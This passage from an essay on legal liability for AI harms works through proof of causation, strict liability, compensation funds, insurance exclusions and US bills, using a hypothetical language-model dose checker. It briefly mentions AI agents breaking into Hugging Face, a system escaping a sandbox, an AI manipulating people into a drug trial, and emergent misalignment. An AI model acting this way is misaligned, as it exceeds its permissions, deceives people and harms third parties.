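In an English or American civil case, the claimant has to prove each part of the claim on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. The patient has to show that the checker displayed 300 milligrams, that a defect or somebody's carelessness was the reason, and that the overdose caused the injury. (The pharmacist might have misread the screen, and someone with weak kidneys might have fallen ill anyway.)

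An expert can enter the same details into the rule table and get 300 again, but the language model may not repeat the error, and the supplier may have replaced it by the time the case reaches court. Even an expert with full access may be unable to say why the model doubled this dose. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a system's reasoning may not be recoverable afterwards.

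### Twelve harmful answers in a thousand

Suppose the supplier has kept the old model. The patient's expert submits the pharmacist's note 1,000 times, and 12 of the answers are 300 milligrams. The true rate is probably between 0.6% and 2.1%. The result makes the pharmacist's account more believable, and the supplier can no longer say that such an error is impossible. But a tendency to make the error doesn't prove that the checker made it on the day in question, or show what caused it.

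If none of the 1,000 answers had been wrong, that would have proved very little, because a checker that makes this error once in 20,000 tries has a 95% chance of not making it in 1,000 reruns. AECL's engineers overlooked this when they couldn't reproduce the Therac-25's malfunction.

The expert can gather evidence about the cause by changing one thing and comparing reruns. Suppose the patient argues that the supplier should have instructed the model to state the kidney result before calculating the dose. The expert runs the model on the note 20,000 times without that instruction and gets 240 overdoses, then 20,000 times with it and gets 60. The instruction would have prevented at least three-quarters of the overdoses, so leaving it out more likely than not caused this one.

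The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to do this kind of work. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce suggests simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. Such experiments are impossible for most kinds of accident. For example, nobody can repeat the same operation on the same patient 20,000 times. In this respect, a language model's failure can be easier to investigate than a surgeon's error, if the model still exists.

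### What an exact replay needs

An investigator who wants to recreate one particular answer, rather than estimate how often it occurs, needs several records.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A later version may answer differently |
| Full input | It includes the supplier's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the system looked up |
| Random seed | The same seed reproduces the same random draws |
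| Settings | The temperature, for example, changes the chance of each answer |
| Serving software and type of chip | Different rounding can change the answer |

The service's arithmetic must also be unaffected by other users' requests, and a supplier that rents its model may be unable to ensure this.

A log of what the checker displayed and when is the simplest record and the most useful. If the log shows 300 milligrams, the patient doesn't need a replay to prove that the checker displayed it. A replay can confirm that nobody altered the log, but it doesn't explain the error. If the expert added the missing instruction, kept the seed and got 150 milligrams, that wouldn't prove the omission caused the error. The seed fixes the random draws, but the new instruction changes the probabilities they apply to, so the expert would still have to try many seeds.

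Enyo Law recommends preserving audit logs, metadata, test documents and model cards (developers' descriptions of their models). In a negligence claim, test documents may matter more than repeating the failure, because they show what the supplier knew.

Records may disappear before anybody asks for them. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers and deployers will have to keep logs for at least six months. Under the new product liability directive, a patient has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Unless another law required longer storage, a provider could delete its logs after six months, leaving most patients without the records needed to replay the failure. It may have a good reason to delete them, since they contain a lot of health data.

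### From 2% to 3%

Some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose a hospital carelessly introduces an unsuitable AI tool to help doctors read scans, and the share of wrong diagnoses rises from 2% to 3%. Out of 1,000 patients, 30 now get a wrong diagnosis, and 20 of them would have got one anyway, so the tool caused the other 10 errors. If nobody can tell which 10, each of the 30 patients can show only a one-in-three chance that the tool caused the error, which is too low to win a claim.

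If the risk rises from r to R, the share of cases due to the increase is (R − r)/R. This is more than half only if R is more than twice r, so wrong diagnoses would have to rise above 4% before these patients could win on statistics alone. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), women who had taken newer contraceptive pills sued over blood clots and lost. The judge found that the pills had multiplied the risk by about 1.7, which made them responsible for roughly 41% of the clots.

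English courts don't award a quarter of the compensation for a one-in-four chance that negligence caused an injury. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for several days. There was a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the compensation for the disability, but the House of Lords reduced this to nothing.

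The one-third figure is correct only if the tool adds errors without preventing any. A learned tool may correct some of the doctors' mistakes and introduce new ones. If it prevented 15 of the 20 old errors and caused 25 new ones, the total would still be 30, but the tool would have caused 83% of them. The overall rates can't distinguish these situations. The hospital could distinguish them by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the tool's. A patient whose doctor wrote "fracture" and deleted it after the tool disagreed would have much better evidence than any statistic.

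### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Sometimes a court can infer carelessness from the accident itself, which lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The accident must be of a kind that doesn't normally happen when people take care, and its cause must have been under the defendant's control. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He didn't have to explain how it fell.

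This inference is weaker for language models, because a careful supplier's model also makes mistakes. Suppose ten suppliers each provide 20,000 doses. Nine are careful, and their checkers make one error each. The tenth is careless, and its checker makes ten. Of the 19 wrong doses, 10 came from the careless supplier, so a patient given a wrong dose who knows nothing else has a 53% chance of having used its checker. But one of those ten errors would have happened even if the supplier had been careful. Carelessness therefore caused only 9 of the 19 errors, or 47%, which is just under half and so too few to prove that it caused this patient's wrong dose.

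No court would do this calculation with invented numbers, but it shows why one wrong answer is weak evidence of carelessness. The tribunal in *Moffatt* nevertheless inferred carelessness from one. A series of similar errors would be much stronger evidence.

A claimant can win without reproducing the failure. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a crash in which a Camry sped out of control and a passenger died, even though there was no record of the car's software holding the throttle open. An expert who had studied the hand-written throttle software testified that a software failure could do this and leave no trace.

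### River pollution, asbestos and a premature baby

English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Two exceptions to this test might help people harmed by AI.

One exception is material contribution to damage, which applies when several wrongdoers contribute to a single harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. If neither amount was enough alone, the ordinary test already works, because the river would have stayed below the threshold without either plant. The exception is more useful if there are three plants and any two would have been enough, because each could then say that the harm would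 have happened without it.

The dose checker's supplier, the model developer and the pharmacy chain could be in the same position if each made a careless mistake and any two of those mistakes would have been enough to cause the overdose. But this exception doesn't help the thirty misdiagnosed patients, because none of them can show that the tool contributed to their own diagnosis.

The other exception, material increase in risk, could help them. It comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), which concerned men who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working for several careless employers. Scientists couldn't tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk.

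If a court extended this to the scanning tool, all thirty patients could win, although the tool harmed only ten. If each were fully compensated, the hospital would pay for three times the harm it caused. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed this, but only for mesothelioma. Under the *Barker* rule, each patient would get a third of their loss. The hospital would then pay the right total, but twenty patients would get money for errors the tool didn't cause.

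This extension is far from certain. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby went blind. Oxygen can cause blindness, but so can four other conditions the baby had. The House of Lords held that adding one more possible cause did not prove that the oxygen had caused the blindness, and ordered a new trial. The misdiagnosed patients' situation is probably closer to *Wilsher* than to *Fairchild*, because a doctor's mistake and a tool's error are different kinds of cause.

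### Is that enough?

The Taskforce thinks English law can deal with the problems of proving causation in AI cases. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes its view that these problems are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Taskforce sees no reason why courts couldn't apply either exception to AI when the ordinary test is impractical.

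The Taskforce also says that if a defendant's failure to keep information added to the uncertainty, a court can draw inferences against the defendant or view the claimant's evidence more generously. robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026) reports that the January draft cited *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010). In that case, a shipping company had never measured the noise on its ships, so the Court of Appeal took a generous view of the evidence that noise had damaged a crew member's hearing.

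But the shipping company had a duty to measure the noise. It is unclear whether a software supplier has a similar duty to log what its product does. A court would probably expect the dose checker's supplier to record the doses it displayed. It might not expect the supplier to store every random seed, at least until other suppliers commonly do.

Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged that people had raised possible "liability gaps" during the consultation, including proof of causation. He told the Law Gazette that "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases", but considered the gap more theoretical than real because courts had found solutions before, as in mesothelioma cases.

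That is reasonable for the dose checker, where a log and some reruns would settle most disputes, but less reassuring for the misdiagnosed patients. Judges can create an exception when the ordinary rule seems unjust, as they did in *Fairchild*, but they often don't, as in *Wilsher*. A&O Shearman adds that courts have never applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so a business that lost money would have an even weaker argument.

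### Europe's rules on evidence

The European Union's product liability directive leaves the burden of proof on the patient but makes it lighter in several ways.

Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the supplier has to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as logs, test results and reports of earlier errors. A court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. Under recital 42, the supplier may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying material it already has. That would cover a list of every overdose in its logs, but probably not 20,000 reruns. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so the patient has a reason to sue the model developer as well as the supplier.

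In some situations, the court must presume part of the patient's case unless the defendant disproves it.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
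| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The safety rules in the table include any legal requirement to log how the product operates. A missing log can therefore help the patient, but only if the law required the log. The AI Act's logging duties for products like the dose checker don't start until August 2028, so until then the patient would have to find such a duty in another law.

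The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A dose checker that displays twice the dose in the dosing guide has plainly failed to do its job, so the patient has a better argument than a supplier who claims that an occasional wrong answer is normal for a language model. It would be harder to call a chatbot's bad advice an obvious malfunction.

The last row is meant for complex technologies such as machine learning. Under recital 48, the patient doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes the causal link hard to prove. The patient then only has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a term the directive doesn't define. This could make a large difference in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact rather than just find it more probable than not. But few people would call a one-in-three chance likely, so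 the thirty misdiagnosed patients might lose under the directive too.

A supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, most obviously with good records. If the log shows that the checker displayed 150 milligrams, the patient's claim against the supplier probably fails.

People in some countries may have to wait for these rules. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

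### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over carelessness instead of a defective product. Vos dates the announcement of its withdrawal to 11 February 2025. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October that year.

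Suppose an employer's AI system rejects a qualified applicant because of her sex. Discrimination alone doesn't give her a claim under the product liability directive. She could sue under national law, but might be unable to show why the system rejected her. Under the withdrawn proposal, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system like this one, even before she sued. If she proved that the developer had carelessly broken the AI Act's rules on training data, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would generally have presumed that it had.

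The proposal would also have helped businesses, and people suing a deployer. The product liability directive is mainly about manufacturers, so it doesn't help a patient who accuses the pharmacy chain of poor supervision. It also doesn't help someone who loses money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

The loss was still fairly modest, because claimants would have had to prove carelessness themselves. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

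The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) also connects the proposal's withdrawal with the Commission's efforts to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents.

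This is a weak argument about compensation, because a fine under the AI Act goes to the authorities, not to the rejected applicant. A better argument is that the proposal would have added complicated rules of proof to 27 different national negligence laws before courts had decided enough AI cases to show where claimants needed help.

On the other side, the socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* treats the proposal as recognizing that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage when it comes to evidence. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. But her comparison fits the product liability directive much better than the withdrawn proposal. The maker of a defective charger has to pay even if it was careful, whereas a careful AI developer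 would have owed nothing under the proposal.

Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI, where the gap in current law is clearer. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The product liability directive does not cover companies' losses or products still in testing. A company harmed in this way would therefore have to prove carelessness under national law, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs.

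## Who should pay for harm that nobody could foresee?

Suppose the dose checker injures a patient in a way that no language model has injured anyone before, and the patient loses 20,000 euros. The supplier tested it on 60,000 realistic notes, no reasonable firm would have looked for this failure, and the patient can't show a defect. A concrete example is hard to give because anyone who can describe such a harm can also foresee it. The nearest real case is a developer whose model began producing malicious output in 2024, before anyone had reported emergent misalignment.

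If the law does nothing, the patient bears that loss. The law could instead make the pharmacy chain or the supplier pay, or spread the cost through insurance or a fund. Making somebody pay doesn't require blaming them, so the law would still have to settle who pays even if there were a gap in moral responsibility. Courts already have rules on who pays for harm caused by employees, animals and explosives, none of which is fully predictable.

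### The checker as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. In *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), a petrol station attendant attacked a customer, and the supermarket had to pay even though the attendant's supervisor had tried to stop him. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, has some control over how employees do it, and can insure against mistakes more easily than employees can.

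The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write in *AI and Liability* (2026) that AI agents are "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". They argue that a company that hires people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in the summaries, so it should also be liable if an AI system writes them. Otherwise, companies could save money by replacing staff with software whose mistakes cost them nothing.

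The chain could save a lot of money without making patients any safer. Pharmacists working alone make 400 errors in two million doses. If every error is careless and one in ten causes a loss of 20,000 euros, the chain owes patients 800,000 euros a year. If a checker set the doses instead and made as many errors, the chain might owe nothing unless patients could prove that the chain or its staff had been careless.

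English law doesn't treat the checker as an employee. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong and an AI system isn't a person. Whittaker explains that an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. This is consistent with Schneier and Sanders's argument, which is about what the law should be. Parliament could adopt their rule by statute.

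Treating the checker as if it were the chain's employee might still not help the patient with the new kind of injury, because an employer pays only if the employee did something wrong. A court could easily say that a human pharmacist who doubled a dose was careless, and make the chain pay when the checker does the same. But it would struggle to say what a careful pharmacist would have done to avoid a harm that no pharmacist has ever caused.

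It is also unclear who the employer would be. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, treats AI systems as agents but discusses how hard it is to identify the principal, the person an agent acts for, when there may be several. A developer trained the checker's model, the supplier gives it instructions, and the chain profits from its answers. Thousands of other firms also use the same model.

Vladeck (2014) notes in *Machines Without Principals* that an agent who defies instructions and goes off on a "frolic" no longer acts as an agent, so the employer may not have to pay. The comparison with employees could therefore fail when an AI system acts most independently, although English courts sometimes make employers pay for very surprising behaviour, as in *Mohamud*.

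The Taskforce prefers to compare AI with children. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce notes that a child's act, even a deliberate one, usually doesn't break the chain of causation. By the same reasoning, a careless firm couldn't use the AI's behaviour as an excuse. But English parents have to pay for what their children do only if the parents were careless themselves, so the comparison gives no reason to make a careful supplier pay.

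### Duties that a hospital can't hand over

The Taskforce's final statement added a discussion of non-delegable duties, which a person or organisation can't discharge by hiring somebody else. Hospitals owe such duties to patients, and employers owe them to their staff. If an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in it harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer. Mishcon de Reya adds that this applies even if the trust wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI.

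For a hospital pharmacy, this comes close to what Schneier and Sanders want, but whether it covers a high-street chain is less clear. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a girl who suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by contractors, the Supreme Court limited these duties mainly to people in the defendant's care, such as patients and pupils. Someone who collects tablets from a shop is less obviously in its care.

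*Woodland* also requires that whoever did the delegated work was negligent. Mills & Reeve seems to assume something similar when it says the trust may seek a contribution from "the party actually at fault", such as the developer. If the hospital, the supplier and the model developer were all careful, the patient will probably lose. For the patient to win, a court would have to hold that a hospital promises a good result, but English law has nearly always required only careful treatment.

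### Horses, tigers and reservoirs

Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, pays for any damage it does, with a few exceptions. A keeper of a horse or a dog who was not at fault generally pays only if the damage came from a characteristic the keeper knew about. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses into breaking out of their field at night, and one collided with a car. The keepers had fenced the field adequately, but the House of Lords held them liable because they knew that horses can bolt when they panic. The justification is that keepers choose to have the animal, benefit from it and are the only people who can fence it in.

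Treating AI like a horse would make somebody pay for the checker's ordinary errors, because everyone involved knows that it sometimes gives a wrong dose. The rule for horses wouldn't cover a new kind of harm, which comes from a characteristic nobody knew about. The rule for tigers would, but it applies to tigers because people know how dangerous they are, whereas the checker makes a quarter as many errors as pharmacists working alone.

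Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, describe liability for animals as one of several ways the law traces harm done by objects back to people. They think treating something as an object works best when people can control and predict it. With AI, control is also split. The horse's keeper decides where it lives, and nobody designed the horse. The pharmacy chain decides when to use the checker, but the supplier built it and can change every copy overnight. If the chain counts as the keeper, the chain pays, even though it knows less about the system than the supplier does.

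The rule for dangerous activities comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless. American courts developed a similar rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Some activities remain very risky however carefully people do them, and it seems fair that whoever profits from them should pay for the damage.

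Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that this rule probably fits some AI. Desai's best example is a system that escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The rule applies only to activities that are not in common use, so it probably would not cover a widely sold dose checker, which also makes patients safer. Courts have become reluctant to apply the rule at all, and *Just Strict Liability* calls this area of law "moribund".

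In England, even this rule doesn't cover harm nobody could foresee. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery had repeatedly spilled small amounts of solvent, which seeped through the ground and polluted a borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the rule in *Rylands* applies only to foreseeable kinds of damage. Nobody could have foreseen this kind when the spills happened, so the water company lost. The patient would lose for the same reason.

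### Liability without fault

Vladeck proposes a new rule, "completely uncoupled from notions of fault", that would make a driverless car's creators pay for inexplicable one-off accidents. In one example, engineers have told a car to avoid hitting people at all costs. A pedestrian darts into the road, and instead of swerving or braking hard, the car brakes gently and hits her. If many cars did this, a court could infer a defect. The new rule is for accidents with no such pattern, though Vladeck accepts that inexplicable one-off accidents may turn out not to exist.

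Vladeck thinks it unfair for blameless people to bear such losses when the makers can recover the cost through their prices. The rule would save money on lawyers and experts, and firms could plan more easily knowing they would have to pay. For the dose checker, one new injury a year costing 20,000 euros would add 1 cent to the price of each of its two million answers. Vladeck expects driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, so his argument also works for a product that prevents more injuries than it causes, unlike the comparison with dynamite.

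Making only the final manufacturer pay may be unfair when another firm's component could have caused the harm. Vladeck suggests making all the firms that built the car jointly liable without working out what each did. The dose checker's supplier would probably welcome this. A&O Shearman calls firms in the supplier's position the "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass liability back to the model developer.

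In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives another reason for strict liability. In a negligence case about a car accident, he points out, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask how a developer tested its model, but probably not whether the developer should have released it at all. Under strict liability, the developer has a reason to consider whether to release the model because it has to pay for any harm the model causes.

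Weil's argument is weaker for unforeseen harm, because nobody can estimate the cost of a failure they haven't imagined. But under strict liability, not knowing about a failure is no excuse, so the supplier could still have more reason to search for unfamiliar failures and to release the checker to a few pharmacies first.

### Would strict liability keep good products off the market?

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) argues that strict liability for all AI would "strangle AI innovation" and leave society worse off. Weil replies that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay a price that covers the liability.

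This reply assumes that customers pay for the benefits. The dose checker prevents 300 errors a year, which saves patients 600,000 euros, but the supplier earns only what the chain pays it. Suppose its profit is 100,000 euros. If it had to compensate the ten patients the checker still injures each year, it would owe 200,000 euros and might withdraw the checker, and 30 more patients a year would be hurt. The supplier could cover the compensation by raising its price. The chain would have a financial reason to pay more if it otherwise owed 800,000 euros for its pharmacists' mistakes, but not if patients bore those losses themselves. Strict liability for AI is therefore less likely to make suppliers withdraw safe products if people and their employers also have to pay for human errors.

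Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also make negligence claims harder to win. They would add the social usefulness of AI, U, to the cost of the precaution in the Hand formula, so that a court would find carelessness only if P × L > B + U. Suppose the dose checker's usefulness is 600,000 euros a year. The recalculation program costs 50,000 euros and prevents 160,000 euros of harm, but the supplier could leave it out because 160,000 is less than 650,000. The checker would be just as useful with the program installed, so a court should count only any usefulness lost by taking the precaution.

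Another objection is that makers can't control how people use their products, while users are often better placed to take care. If the model developer paid for every injury, the chain might stop supervising the checker. This is a good argument for making careless users pay a share when the errors are ordinary. It is much weaker when the harm is unforeseeable, because then the chain couldn't have prevented it either. The loss then has to fall on someone who couldn't have prevented it, and the supplier can spread 20,000 euros more easily than the patient can.

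### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Liability stops influencing a company once the harm exceeds what it can pay. A firm worth 10 billion euros loses everything whether its model does 20 billion euros of damage or 2 trillion.

Weil would therefore use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In Weil's example, a system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Those injured could sue for their injuries, and the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that a similarly deceptive system might cause.

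Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1 trillion euros, and 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe. If the responsible firm paid an extra 1 billion euros for each near miss, firms would on average pay for the catastrophe in advance. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the firm would have to pay an extra 100 billion euros for each one, which few firms could afford. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, the plan also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

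Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route to changing this. The discussion under that article also raises the danger that firms might learn to prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of a large one. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that punitive damages would make firms much more careful, and proposes instead that the government insure these risks and charge firms according to how risky they are.

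*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) favours the approach that governments took to nuclear power. The developer of an advanced model would be solely liable for certain catastrophes, regardless of fault but up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Weil rejects the limit because, although it helps to guarantee compensation, it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. The patient who has lost 20,000 euros needs neither scheme, unless the new failure is a sign of something much worse.

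### Compensation funds

A fund can pay injured people without a court deciding who was at fault. The United States has had one for childhood vaccines since the 1980s. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose funds for AI, modelled on schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. They also describe law professor Tracy Pearl's earlier proposal for driverless cars.

| Fund | Who pays in | Who could claim |
|---|---|---|
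| US vaccine fund | Vaccine makers, through a tax on sales | People injured by certain vaccines |
| Pearl's proposal | Buyers and sellers of driverless cars, through a tax on sales | People injured in crashes, and families of those killed |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi's proposal | AI firms, in advance, with riskier firms paying more | People who can't win in court because the harm was unforeseeable or the case too complex |

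Erdélyi and Erdélyi would create a separate fund for each industry and make membership compulsory, because the riskiest firms would otherwise be the most eager to join. Anyone who accepted a payment from a fund would give up the right to sue.

It is hard to charge firms according to risk when nobody has imagined the risk. A fund could instead base charges on rough substitutes, such as how many people use a system and how much it can do without supervision. A levy of 1 cent per answer would raise 20,000 euros a year from the dose checker, enough to compensate one patient. If 500 similar products each raised the same amount, the fund could compensate 500 patients a year, regardless of which product had the unforeseen failure.

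The proposal would also require the patient to make conflicting arguments. To win in court, the patient has to show that the supplier should have foreseen the harm, but to claim from a fund for unforeseeable harm, the patient would have to argue that nobody could have. The fund could avoid this conflict by paying first and then recovering the money from any careless firm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that such recovery rights make no-fault schemes slower and more expensive, but without them, firms have less reason to be careful.

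Governments could contribute too, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* questions whether public money should cover private technological risks that don't clearly produce a public good the way vaccination does. When one patient is injured and the supplier is solvent, strict liability would be simpler than setting up a fund. A fund becomes more useful when the supplier has gone bankrupt or the same failure injures thousands of people.

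### What insurers will cover

Strict liability gives the patient little if the supplier has neither money nor insurance. Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that they often covered AI losses by implication, for example as software errors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI loss seen so far.

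Some insurers were already trying to change this. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. New exclusions from Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, took effect in January 2026. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk as saying they are meant to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure".

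Verisk's definition covers a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A supplier whose policy contains the exclusion could therefore lose cover for the language-model version of the dose checker but keep it for the rule table. Switching off the model's randomness wouldn't restore the cover, because the definition applies to systems that learn from data, whether or not their output is random.

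According to a lawyer quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, the exclusions help insurers to define, price and manage AI risks. Insurers can price the dose checker's ordinary errors if they know its failure rate. But they have no record from which to price a new kind of failure, and it may affect every copy of a model on the same day. An insurer can pay for a fire at one pharmacy from the premiums of all the others, but if a software update injures 5,000 patients in hundreds of pharmacies, the insurer faces claims of 100 million euros at once.

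It isn't clear how many policies now exclude AI. Verisk's wording is optional, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists other policies, such as cyber insurance, that may still pay for some AI losses. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were filing more exclusions with regulators, but that nobody would know how widely insurers were using them until customers renewed their policies. By November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) described exclusions as spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, though Kenneally's company sells evidence for pricing AI risks and so benefits from the concern.

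Other insurers are adding cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state that their policies cover AI, while American insurers still focus on exclusions. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for chatbot errors through Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI models. Its policies can pay when a model performs worse than it did when first assessed. This cover suits a rise in the dose checker's failure rate much better than a failure nobody has thought to measure. If a policy still doesn't mention AI, the supplier may not find out whether it is insured until a patient claims. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warns of disputes over such policies.

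### Bills in the United States

In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models. They argued that this liability would lead companies to do more to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Liability for misuse wouldn't help the patient, because nobody misused the dose checker.

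Two earlier Senate bills deal more directly with products like it. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers under federal law, though the patient would still have to show something like a defect or carelessness. The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their system, as long as they publish certain information about how it works. The patient might then have a claim only against the pharmacist and the chain. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Desai notes that several winners of November's elections plan to regulate AI, so similar proposals may return.

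States can also change their own liability law, as California did when it barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, S 358, proposed a rule close to the employee model. Developers of certain large models would have to pay, even if they had been careful, when a model injured someone other than its user through conduct that would be negligent in a person. A patient who received a double dose might well win under that rule, but the patient with the new kind of injury would still have to persuade a court that a careful person would have avoided it.
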